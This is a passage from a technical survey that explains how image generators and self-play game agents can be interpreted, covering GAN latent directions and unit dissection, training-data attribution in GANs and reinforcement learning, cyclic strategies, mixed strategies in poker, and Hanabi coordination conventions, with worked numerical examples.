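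Voynov and Babenko search for the directions by training a matrix of candidates together with a classifier. The classifier receives the images from before and after a step along one direction and predicts which direction it was. This training favors directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. The classifier's accuracy shows that the effects are distinct, but a person still has to decide what each effect is.

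StyleGAN converts the latent code into scale factors for individual channels inside the network, so researchers can study these style channels as well as the code. The StyleSpace approach examines them one at a time. The rotation argument is weaker for these channels because the nonlinear steps between layers act on each channel separately, so a later layer can't generally undo a rotation that mixes them.

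All of these methods need someone to look at the images and supply a name. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses a multimodal model, which handles both images and text, to do this. For a variational autoencoder, the program changes one latent number from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5 and prompts the model to describe the pattern in the resulting images. It repeats the prompt several times, measures how similar the answers are, and reports "No clear explanation" if they differ too much. It also adds a hint about how the code should behave. For a disentangled code, for example, it provides two rows of images and says in the prompt that both have the same pattern of change.

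Zhu and colleagues used standard measures of text similarity to compare the descriptions with those written by three human annotators. With GPT-4o and a diffusion model of celebrity faces, the score for shared word sequences rose from 0.11 to 18.49 out of 100. Without the hint telling GPT-4o what structure to expect, the score was only 0.19, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the hint. They tested variational autoencoders and diffusion models but no GANs, although the method needs only a code to vary and images to show.

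An entangled code like G′'s would probably cause labelling errors. In an earlier study, *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-vision typically named only one factor when several changed together. It also labelled a change in wall orientation as a change in background colour. Newer models probably describe images better, but repeating the question measures only how consistent their answers are. If a model outputs "smile" every time for w₁, the program will report "smile" with high confidence and omit age.

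### Matching units to objects

A unit in an image generator is one channel of a layer, and it holds a small grid of activations, each tied to a region of the picture. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) adapted Network Dissection to generators of scenes such as kitchens and churches. A segmentation network trained on human labels marked the tables, sofas and trees in each generated image. A unit's score for "table" is the area where its most active region overlaps the marked tables, divided by the area that either covers.

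One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables of many colours, materials and shapes. If the two areas are the same size, this means they share about half their pixels. The cut-off for a match was 0.05.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to describe all 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these, and most raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. People did not agree on a word for the other 311 units, about 60% of the layer.

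What a unit matches also depends on the depth of its layer. Almost no units in the first convolutional layer, one step from the latent code, matched objects, as one might expect from a code with no named coordinates. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and parts, and units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

A unit that is active wherever there is a tree may still play no part in generating it. To test this, Bau and colleagues switched sets of units off, or forced them to a high value, and measured how much of the object disappeared or appeared. In a conference-room generator, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Tables and chairs got smaller but rarely vanished. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the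 generator has learned which objects are optional in a scene.

Forcing 20 door units to activate in a generator of church images added doors that matched the building's style and angle, but only in plausible places, never in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently suppress the signal in implausible places, though the researchers could not determine how. Describing these units as making doors is therefore useful but incomplete.

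The most practical result was a way to reduce visible flaws in generated images. In about ten minutes, a person looking at the ten images that most activated each unit found 20 units associated with distorted patches. Bau and colleagues then generated 10,000 images in which these units were highly active. Switching the units off improved the images' FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Raters preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time. The average image would improve less, because the test used images where the faulty units were active. Even so, the result supports the explanation that these units cause the flaws, since switching them off would probably not have helped if that explanation were wrong.

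The discriminator can also affect how easy the generator is to explain. When ProGAN's discriminator received statistics about the whole batch of images, the generator's units matched over 40% more types of object, part and material. The same statistics may have made the discriminator harder to explain, by making its scores less informative about single images.

### A classifier and a generator compared

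Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the same matching method to a supervised scene classifier and to ProGAN. Both layers they compared have 512 units.

| | Scene classifier | ProGAN generator |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.8 million photographs in 365 labelled scene types | 2.2 million unlabelled kitchen photographs |
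| Layer with the most matches | The last convolutional layer, for objects | A middle layer, for objects and parts |
| Matches in that layer | 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials, 8 colours | 19 units for objects, 41 for parts, 1 for a material, 6 for colours |
| One unit as a detector | Aeroplanes, 85.6% accuracy | Large windows, 78.2% accuracy |
| Effect of switching off 20 units | Ski-resort accuracy falls from 81.4% to 53.5% (chance is 50%) | Tree pixels fall by 53.3% in a church generator |

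The table suggests, but doesn't establish, that the classifier has more object concepts than the generator. It counts distinct concepts for the classifier but units for the generator, and several units can match one concept. The generator's kitchens also contain fewer kinds of object than the classifier's 365 types of scene. The comparison does show that a GAN trained without labels can develop many units with recognisable meanings. Training without labels doesn't always have this result, since the self-supervised networks in the earlier Network Dissection study had relatively few object detectors. Perhaps an oven unit is more useful for drawing an oven than for restoring the colours of a photograph.

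The numbers for switching off units are also hard to compare between the classifier and the generator. For the classifier, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units whose individual removal most reduced ski-resort accuracy. For the generator, they chose the 20 units that best matched trees, which aren't necessarily the ones that contribute most to drawing them. The trees that remained after those units were switched off may come from units that the matching missed. The generator also drew many large windows while its best window unit was inactive, which suggests that several units can produce the same feature.

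Generators and classifiers differ most in what a unit's name means. A classifier's tree unit responds to an existing image, so its response can be incorrect, whereas a generator's tree unit helps produce the image. When Bau and colleagues switched off the tree units, the generator filled in the walls and windows behind the trees. Ablating a generator's units produces a picture that anyone can inspect, so explanations of what they do are easier to check than explanations of a classifier's units.

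### Objects that never appear

Studying a generator's units reveals little about objects it never generates. If none of its church images include people, no unit can match people, and the list of matched concepts won't show that anything is missing. A labelled test set would expose the same gap in a supervised classifier, because the classifier would get the pictures of people wrong.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for such gaps by comparing generated images with photographs. They segmented 10,000 of each into 336 classes of object and recorded how many pixels each class covered. They summarised the difference in one number, which would be zero if the average pixel counts and the relationships between classes matched exactly. For bedrooms, it was 428.4 for the older WGAN-GP, 85.2 for ProGAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedroom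 photographs differed by 5.57, so StyleGAN's gap was about four times the sampling noise.

In the class-by-class comparison, ProGAN's bedrooms had too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps, and its churches had too few people, cars and fences. StyleGAN's bedrooms still had too few doors, wardrobes and people.

These averages don't show what happens in an individual picture, so Bau and colleagues tried to make the generator reproduce real photographs. Because searching for the right latent code worked poorly in a 15-layer network, they searched instead for activations partway through the network from which the later layers could rebuild the photograph. The later layers can produce anything the full generator can, so if they can't produce an object, neither can the full generator. The search is unlikely to be the cause of failures on photographs, since it was almost perfect on the generator's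 own images.

The generators left some objects out entirely rather than blurring or distorting them, and the rest of the scene looked plausible. A large figure in front of a church disappeared, and so did a fence. A dining table with a white cloth, which was not in the bedroom generator's training data, came out looking like a bed.

Competition with the discriminator may encourage a generator to leave people out. A church without people is a realistic picture, so a discriminator that looks at one image at a time can't detect the omission, but it can easily spot a badly drawn person. A perfect discriminator would correct the problem by giving higher scores to images with people. Real discriminators are less reliable, and the generator may score better by leaving people out than by drawing them badly. Bau and colleagues did not test this explanation. They leave open why a generator neglects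 people when people are more common in the photographs than, for example, fountains.

### Sparse features and circuits in generators

Diffusion models, which learn without a GAN-style discriminator, also omit things. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) studied PixArt, Kandinsky and two versions of Stable Diffusion. They generated images from the captions of real photographs and compared how strongly 32,000 learned concepts appeared in the generated images and in the photographs. The models rarely produced bird feeders, DVD discs or the white space on documents, and they produced too many palm trees and wooden backgrounds. Unlike segmentation, this approach doesn't need a predefined list of object classes.

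The study applied its sparse autoencoder to features that DINOv2, a vision network separate from the generators, computed from the finished images. The results therefore describe what the generators produce, but not how they produce it. The same comparison needs only a set of real images and a set of generated ones, so it should also work for a GAN.

Bohacek and colleagues cite sparse coding work on concepts inside diffusion models. For earlier types of generator, they describe methods that require people to define the concepts first. This difference may have more to do with timing than with adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder needs only activations, so it could also be applied to a GAN's generator, but diffusion models had become the dominant image generators by the time sparse autoencoders were popular.

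Tracing circuits, the connections through which units influence each other, is a more ambitious goal. Mohammad and Bayazıt attempt this with an attribution graph for a GAN that generates faces. The graph joins two channels in neighbouring layers if changing the first noticeably alters how much the second matters for a class score. People defined the classes, so the method depends on labels, like InterFaceGAN.

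In the face generator, Mohammad and Bayazıt found three to five channels that gathered most of the information about skin tone and facial structure. Where the generator confused race with lighting, they report a direct connection from early texture channels to the demographic output. Their definition of the graph allows edges only between neighbouring layers, so it is unclear how the graph could contain such a connection. They tested for causes by shifting numbers in the latent code rather than changing the channels themselves, so the test supports the proposed circuit only indirectly.

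Their full method reduced the largest gap between demographic groups to 0.041, from 0.070 in a version that already penalised bias. It added attribution graphs, causal tests and a repair step together, and the experiments that removed these parts one at a time used text classifiers. The improvement on faces could therefore have come from any of the three parts. For now, the evidence for readable circuits in GANs is much weaker than for readable units.

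Even a convincing circuit might not be the only explanation that fits, and supervised networks have this problem too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough that the researchers could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of simple logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

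The explanation of a network trained on XOR was far from unique, even though XOR has named inputs and a known right answer for every example. A GAN's generator has the same ambiguity in its hidden layers, and its latent code adds ambiguity at the input. Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more valid explanations, but that training one network on up to four logical tasks at once reduced the number. A scene generator is very large and has to draw many different things, so it is hard to guess whether such a network would have more competing explanations than a classifier of the same size.

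## Tracing behaviour back to training data

Another way to explain a model's output is to find the training examples that led to it. Refitting the loan classifier without one application is quick, but refitting a large network once for every example would take far too long, so researchers estimate the effect of leaving each example out.

### Removing one example from a supervised model

Influence functions, as Koh and Liang apply them in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), start from the average loss over n examples, in which each example has a weight of 1/n. Removing an example means lowering its weight by 1/n. If θ* stands for the parameters that minimise the average loss, the parameters without the example are approximately

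θ* + (1/n) H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the removed example's loss at θ*, which measures how strongly that example alone would shift the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and measures how sharply that loss curves. The sharper the curve in a given direction, the less the parameters move in that direction when an example is removed.

Suppose a model predicts the same loan amount for everyone, and its training data are four past loans of 1, 2, 3 and 10. With half the squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average, 4. For the loan of 10, g is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. The formula estimates that removing this loan would lower the prediction by 6/4 = 1.5, to 2.5. Refitting without the loan gives 2. The error shrinks with more data, and with 1,000 loans it would be 0.1% of the true change.

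To explain a particular output, such as one applicant's probability of approval, one multiplies the gradient of that output by the parameter change estimated for each training example. The examples can then be ranked by their estimated effect on the output.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it. Deep networks generally don't meet these conditions, but researchers have applied influence functions to a language model with 52 billion parameters and to diffusion models. An alternative, unrolled differentiation, follows the training run and calculates how a small change in one example's weight would have altered each update. It tends to be more accurate but takes more computation. The paper also proves that influence functions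 approximate unrolled differentiation after long enough training, which may be why they work better than their assumptions suggest.

Training is also random, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training example shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, an effect that a ranking by average shift would have missed.

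All of these calculations hold the rest of the data fixed. That is reasonable for the bank, because deleting one application doesn't change who else applied.

### From the discriminator to the generator

A GAN also trains on a fixed set of photographs, but they reach the generator only through the discriminator, and the generator's loss is a poor guide to image quality. Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) had to work around both of these familiar features of GAN training in *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks*.

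Their solution to the first problem compares two training runs with the same starting parameters and latent codes, one of which skips a particular image. At the step where the image is missing, only the discriminator's parameters change. The generator's parameters begin to differ one step later, because its gradient passes through the discriminator. For small differences,

next change in G ≈ (I − η J_GG) × (change in G) − η J_GD × (change in D)

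where G and D are the parameters of the generator and discriminator, I is the identity matrix and η is the learning rate. J_GG describes how the generator's gradient depends on its own parameters, and J_GD describes how it depends on the discriminator's. (The paper prints a plus sign before the last term, but its general equation implies a minus.) The method for supervised models has only the first term, so it would leave the change in the generator at zero forever. J_GD is the block of cross-derivatives that carries the missing image's effect from one network to the other, and a matching block carries changes in the generator back to the discriminator.

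The two-number GAN from earlier, with the generator's output θ and the discriminator's slope ψ, makes this concrete. With one real number x per step and a step size of 0.1, the updates are

new θ = θ + 0.1ψ
new ψ = ψ + 0.1(x − θ)

If training skips a single real example, x = 2, the slope ψ ends up 0.2 lower than it would have been, while θ is the same. One step later θ is 0.02 lower, and after another step it is 0.04 lower. From then on the gap between the two runs circles as the game itself does. After 16 steps θ is 0.22 lower than in the original run, but after 47 steps it is 0.25 higher. Whether the example raised or lowered the generator's output therefore depends on when training stopped. Image GANs are less regular, but any GAN whose training rotates similarly could have the same problem.

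Estimating these changes requires a record of the whole training run, because J_GD at a given step depends on the parameters both networks had then, which later updates overwrite. Terashita and colleagues therefore save both sets of parameters at every step, along with the learning rates, the latent codes and a list of the real images in the batch. Their program then works backwards from the final generator, one step at a time, and can score every image in the same pass. For a GAN with 10 million parameters and 100,000 training steps, storing the parameters alone would take about 4 terabytes at four bytes each.

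Terashita and colleagues address the second problem by replacing the loss with a measure of image quality, such as FID or the inception score. The inception score is high when a classifier can confidently label each generated image and the labels vary. Both measures have gradients with respect to the generated images, so the method can estimate how removing a training image would change either measure.

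The experiments were small. One GAN learned a two-dimensional bell curve and another learned handwritten digits. For 200 of the 10,000 training examples, Terashita and colleagues compared each example's estimated influence with the effect of rerunning training without it. The estimates ranked the examples significantly better than chance, even when the researchers traced influence back through all 50 epochs (passes through the data). The estimates became less accurate the further back they traced, because every step adds a little approximation error.

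For a more practical test, they used 50,000 examples and traced back only one epoch. They removed the images that the method scored as harmful and reran that epoch. This improved both FID and the inception score more than removing random images or statistical outliers did. Choosing images by their influence on the discriminator's loss also helped, but less, so the loss carries some information about quality.

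Many of the "harmful" images were ordinary handwritten 1s. The generator had been producing too many 1s, and after the removal some latent codes that used to produce a 1 produced other digits. The score therefore reflects the state of the generator as much as the quality of the image. If the generator had been producing too few 1s, the same images would presumably have counted as helpful.

*Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) describes training several copies of ProGAN on datasets that overlapped to different degrees, then training a classifier to tell which copy had made an image. The classifier did equally well at every degree of overlap, even when two training sets differed by just one photograph. Since the amount of overlap made no difference, the classifier was probably recognising something about each training run rather than the effect of the missing photograph. To detect the mark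 a single photograph leaves on a GAN, instead of estimating it, a fair test would also have to compare GANs trained on identical data.

### Replaying the data or collecting it again

Self-play breaks the assumption that removing one training example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. Without one of its training games, AlphaZero's next network would have been slightly different and would have chosen slightly different moves, so it would have learned from different games from then on.

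*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes replay from re-collection. In replay, the changed learner learns from all the later data as originally recorded, while in re-collection it gathers its own later data. The two are equivalent if the data don't depend on the learner, as in supervised training, but otherwise they can give answers with opposite signs.

Rege proves this with a two-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, A and B. Let p be the probability that the learner chooses A. When A pays out, the log-odds of choosing A, log(p / (1 − p)), rise by η/p. When B pays out, they fall by η/(1 − p). Dividing by the probability of the choice gives rare choices a bigger effect. If the chosen machine pays nothing, p stays the same.

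The learner starts with p = 0.25, chooses A and wins. The learning rate in this round is set so that the win raises p to 0.5. In the second and final round, the learning rate is 2, A always wins and B wins 95% of the time. To measure the effect of the first win, we can compare this with what would have happened if the learner had ignored it and started the second round with p still at 0.25.

| Second round | Chance in the original run | Final p with the first win | Final p without it | Chance for the changed learner |
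|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 50% | 0.982 | 0.999 | 25% |
| B pays | 47.5% | 0.018 | 0.023 | 71.25% |
| B pays nothing | 2.5% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 3.75% |

Replay keeps the original chances, which gives an average final p of 0.512 with the first win and 0.517 without it. The win therefore seems to have made the learner slightly less likely to choose A. This happens because a payout from A has a larger effect on a learner that rarely chooses A.

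Re-collection uses the chances in the last column. A learner that ignored its first win would probably choose B next, get paid and go on choosing B. Its average final p is only 0.275, so the first win nearly doubled the final probability of choosing A. Rege's theorem concerns small changes in the weight of the first win rather than its complete removal, but the signs are opposite there too. (The paper's informal explanation involves a first choice that pays nothing, which doesn't fit the update rule, so the proof is a better guide.)

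Keeping more detailed records wouldn't solve the problem in general. Rege shows why with a learner whose state after the first round is a single number s. In the original run s is 0, and changing the weight of the first example by ε changes s to ε. The environment then produces a 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−γs)), where γ is a constant property of the environment, and a 0 otherwise. This outcome is also the final result.

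In the original run s is 0, so a 1 and a 0 are equally likely whatever γ is. Replaying either outcome gives the same final result for every ε, so the influence measured by replay is zero. Under re-collection, the influence of the first example is γ/4, which is 0 in an environment with γ = 0 and 1 in an environment with γ = 4. Both environments produce the same records and the same replays, so no calculation based on those can tell the environments apart.

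An exception is when the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, and we know how likely it would be to choose each one. We can then reweight the recorded data instead of collecting more. In the bandit, ignoring the first win makes A half as likely in the second round and B one and a half times as likely. Weighting the recorded outcomes by those factors gives the right answer, 0.275.

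Self-play seems to meet this condition, since the rules of chess are fixed and the program can calculate the move probabilities for both sides. But the factors multiply over every later move. If the changed network makes each of the 100 moves in a game 5% more likely, that game gets a weight of about 130. If it makes each move 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.006. Across AlphaZero's millions of games, a few with very large weights would dominate the estimate, so the answer could be impossible to calculate reliably even if the records determine it in principle.

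Rege also proved that replay becomes accurate when the learning rate is small and the learner is never nearly certain of its choices. The gap between the two answers then shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The bandit's learning rate of 2 is far larger than is usual in deep learning, so its reversed sign doesn't show that replay would mislead us about a real system.

### Measurements in reinforcement learning

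*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first attribution method for online reinforcement learning, in which a system alternates between collecting data and learning from them. The method examines one round of training at a time, because the data change between rounds but stay fixed within each one. It compares the gradient from each recorded step with the gradient of a target, such as the probability of a particular action. A recorded step gets a high score if training on it pushed the parameters in a direction that raised the target.

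This produced explanations that people can follow. In FrozenLake, a small grid navigation game, the records that most harmed learning were often ones in which the system had misjudged an action, for instance by rating a poor move as much better than average. In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues traced how a car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records were ones in which slowing down had seemed to work well or another action had seemed to work badly, mostly regardless of the traffic. Later, most came from similar situations, in which the car was following another one closely.

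The method describes what happened within a round, but not what the final system would have done if a particular record had been left out of training. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning, mainly because a record's effect is hard to trace through the data the system collects later.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow a record's effect across several rounds. This can change the verdict. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, some records looked harmful in the short term but helped in the long run. For each update in a later round, their estimate is

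new change = A × (change before the update) + B × (change at the start of the round)

where "change" means the difference in parameters caused by removing the record. A describes ordinary learning from the data. B describes how a changed policy would have collected different data, and it resembles J_GD in a GAN, since both carry influence along a route that supervised methods leave out. Setting B to zero gives a simpler version that ignores the effect on data collection.

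Liu and colleagues tested both versions on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that learn to move. For each of 100 random groups of 4,096 records, they removed the group and retrained 32 times with newly collected data. They then checked how well the scores ranked the groups by the effect of removing them. On FrozenLake, they removed single records. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Its first row is for TracIn, the gradient comparison that Hu and colleagues adapted.

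| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
| RL-IF without the data-collection effect | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.461 |
| RL-IF with the data-collection effect | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.687 |

Including the data-collection effect made almost no difference on the two robots. Liu and colleagues also proved that, under certain smoothness assumptions and a steadily falling learning rate, the effect stays a limited correction to ordinary learning. If that held generally, Rege's distinction could often be ignored in practice, though it would still matter in theory.

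Correlations of about 0.2 are low, so both versions miss most of the variation in the measured effects, although some of that variation is probably noise from retraining. Two estimates can also agree while leaving out the same thing. The simplified calculation of B accounts for how a changed policy would act in the recorded situations, but not for how those actions would lead to new ones. This omission seems particularly serious for chess, where one different move can lead to a game the original system never played.

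FrozenLake is a counterexample in the same study. Including the data-collection effect there raised the correlation from 0.461 to 0.687, although the lower figure has a standard error of 0.16. The learning rate on FrozenLake was 50 times higher than on the robots, and the loss surface was much flatter. That fits Rege's result that the gap shrinks as the learning rate falls. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question when the data-collection effect becomes dominant.

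The scores are still useful. Liu and colleagues used the simpler version to remove harmful records during training, and across six tasks this reduced the data-collection rounds needed to match standard training by an average of 42.8%. This is good evidence that the scores detect something real, but weaker evidence that they can explain a particular action, because a filter works as long as it removes more bad records than good ones.

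### What changes with an opponent

The robot tests involved a single agent and two consecutive rounds of training, on simulated ground that didn't adapt as the robot got better at walking. In self-play, removing a game from the training data would change the opponent as well as the player, since they share a network. In AlphaZero, it would also change the training targets that later searches produce. Even if each effect is tiny in one round, they could accumulate over a long run. They could also fade if the network learned the same things from later games.

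Some evidence suggests that the opponent has more than a negligible effect on what an agent learns. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared agents trained to play the card game Big 2 against different opponents. Agents trained against their current selves did better than those trained against earlier saved copies or a fixed program. However, the comparison changed the whole supply of opponents, and a single game might still make no measurable difference.

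Developers of self-play systems already select training data, but this selection doesn't show which data produced a given behaviour. Ataraxos, the system in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), trains only on moves that it estimates to be much better or much worse than average. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, for reasons its developers don't yet understand, improved the final level of play. The filter selects moves by the size of the estimate, not by their effect on the network, so it could keep the kind of record that Hu and colleagues found most harmful, in which the estimate is large but wrong.

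None of these studies traces a self-play system's move back to the training games that led to it. Researchers could start with a small board game. They could save a network partway through self-play, remove a group of games, and continue training in two ways, once on the recorded later games and once on new games that the changed network plays against itself. The difference between the two results would directly measure how much training on the recorded games misses. Researchers would probably have to remove games in groups, because Liu and colleagues found that the effect of a single record is usually tiny compared with the randomness of retraining. For a system that learned from millions of games, such a method may at best identify the kind of game that led to a move.

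## Moves that are good only against certain opponents

Self-play rewards moves that work against copies of the same system. Sometimes those moves are good against any opponent. In many games, though, the value of an action depends entirely on what the other players do, so explaining it means describing the opponents or partners the system trained with.

### Cycles among strategies

In rock-paper-scissors, paper is a good choice only if the opponent plays rock. The game Colonel Blotto has the same structure, but its strategies are less obvious. Two players each divide 10 coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins on an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The division 5, 5, 0 beats 4, 3, 3 by taking the first two areas. It loses to 6, 2, 2, which takes the first and third, and 6, 2, 2 loses to 4, 3, 3. Securing the first area isn't enough to explain why 6, 2, 2 is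 a good choice, because 6, 2, 2 also wins that area against 4, 3, 3 and still loses the game.

Self-play could repeat this cycle forever, with each new version beating the last. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) covers two-player games of this kind, where both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss. It proves that any such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating and the result is the difference between the ratings. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses average out to zero.

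Suppose program A beats B in 80% of their games, B beats C in 80% of theirs, and A and C each win half of the games they play against each other. Each program's score against another is its win rate minus 0.5, and its score against itself is zero. A program's rating is the average of its three scores, which gives 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

| Match | Result | Due to ratings | Due to the cycle |
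|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B against C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C against A | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Only a third of A's margin over B comes from general strength, and the rest comes from how their styles match up. The split also depends on which other programs are in the pool. Without C, the ratings would account for the whole margin, so even the claim that A is stronger than B depends partly on the other programs.

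Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods that train against mixtures of earlier agents, using Blotto and a similar game about allocating resources. The final self-play agent did worst. When they kept every agent that self-play had produced, the collection slightly outperformed two of the other methods in Blotto. Self-play had found useful strategies, but the final agent didn't contain them all.

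Most popular games are less cyclic than Blotto, at least among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that cycles are most common at middling skill and become rarer towards the best and worst play. They tested this on roughly 1,000 agents for each of several small games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards. To measure the cycles, they found an equilibrium mixture of strategies, removed those strategies as a group, and repeated this with the rest. The groups were largest at middling skill, as predicted, although even on a 3×3 Go board the strongest group contained more than one strategy.

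The same shape appeared among 900 agents from AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. That evidence is weaker because AlphaStar's later agents trained specifically to beat earlier ones. *JiangJun* (2023) found the shape in more than 10,000 records of real games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that full-size Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player places stones on its own half of the board to spell out an identity number. The players then win or lose on purpose, following a fixed table that lists the winner for each pair of numbers. Nobody would play like this, so we can learn little about strong Go from this cycle.

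Blotto and a simplified form of poker don't fit the spinning-top pattern. In Blotto, the groups of strategies keep growing as skill increases, because better play means mixing more strategies. The best players' individual choices are therefore the hardest to justify in such games.

### Why heads this time?

A small game shows what it means to mix strategies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 3 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 2 otherwise. If the second player shows heads with probability q, the first player's average winnings are

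heads: 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2
tails: −2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 3q

If q is ½, heads is worth 0.5 and tails −0.5. If q is ¼, heads is worth −0.75 and tails 0.25. At q = 3/8, both are worth −1/8. The same calculation with the second player's payoffs gives 3/8 for the first player too, and these probabilities are the game's equilibrium.

Suppose the first player shows heads in some round. The only explanation for that choice is the random draw, because tails was worth exactly as much. But there is a reason to show heads 3/8 of the time. At 3/8, the first player loses an average of 1/8 per round, whatever the opponent does. At 1/2, an opponent who always showed tails would win an average of 1/2 per round.

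Poker programs have to mix their moves for the same reason, since a player who never bluffs reveals a strong hand by betting. Kuhn poker, the simplified game that Czarnecki and colleagues tested, has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot, receives one card and has one chip left to bet. In one equilibrium, the first player always passes at the start. The second player then bets with a king, passes with a queen, and bluffs with a jack one time in three.

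A first player who holds the queen and faces a bet loses 1 by folding. Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. The second player always bets with the king and bets with the jack a third of the time, so a bet is three times as likely to come from a king as from a jack. Calling therefore has an average result of (2 − 3 × 2) / 4 = −1, the same as folding. If the second player bluffed with the jack more often, the first player should always call with the queen, and if the second player bluffed less often, the first player should always fold it.

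The player with the jack is also indifferent between bluffing and passing. In this equilibrium, an opponent with a king always calls and one with a queen calls one time in three, so either choice loses 1 on average. A saliency map might show that the jack and the opponent's pass led the network to bluff with probability 1/3. It would not show why 1/3 is right, because that depends on how the same network plays when it holds a king instead of the jack.

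This also changes how we check an explanation. The loan classifier's probability of 0.69 estimates how often officers approved similar applicants, so we can compare it with the records. A bluffing probability doesn't estimate anything, so we can test it by training an opponent to exploit it. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) did this with DORA, a self-play agent for the board game Diplomacy. Diplomacy players give their orders simultaneously, so they usually have to randomize their choices to avoid being predictable.

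In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA's average score against top human players was 78%, after a correction for luck. Yet an opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of the time. So although DORA was superhuman, it would be false to explain its play by saying that its move probabilities leave an opponent nothing to exploit.

### Conventions between partners

When players cooperate, an action can be good only because the partner expects it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers, and the only explanation for either agent's choice is that its partner makes the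 same one. Agents from separate training runs usually settle on different levers and score nothing. Agents that have not trained together do best to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both distinguish from the rest.

Hanabi is a card game with many such choices. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and together they try to play cards in order, for up to 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Experienced players also give hints extra meanings by convention.

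Hu and colleagues trained 12 self-play agents with different random seeds and network designs. The agents scored an average of 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with each other. One agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint to mean "play the second card".

Their remedy, Other-Play, relabels the colours at random for each player in every training game. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, training maximises the average of

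score(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all relabellings φ. A rule such as "blue means discard" stops working because the partner may see blue as red. The researchers also tested an extra training task, in which the network predicts whether each card is playable.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
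| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they don't indicate how private an agent's conventions are. Other-Play barely lowered these scores, which suggests that the arbitrary colour codes weren't needed for strong play.

The best Other-Play agent also did better with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with it and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so agents that cooperate well with each other can still do poorly with people.

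Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on a particular colour. One of its agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", which works equally well when the colours are relabelled. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Other-Play agents tend to show that a card is playable by hinting its number. To get an agent that used colours instead, the researchers had to add a reward for colour hints.

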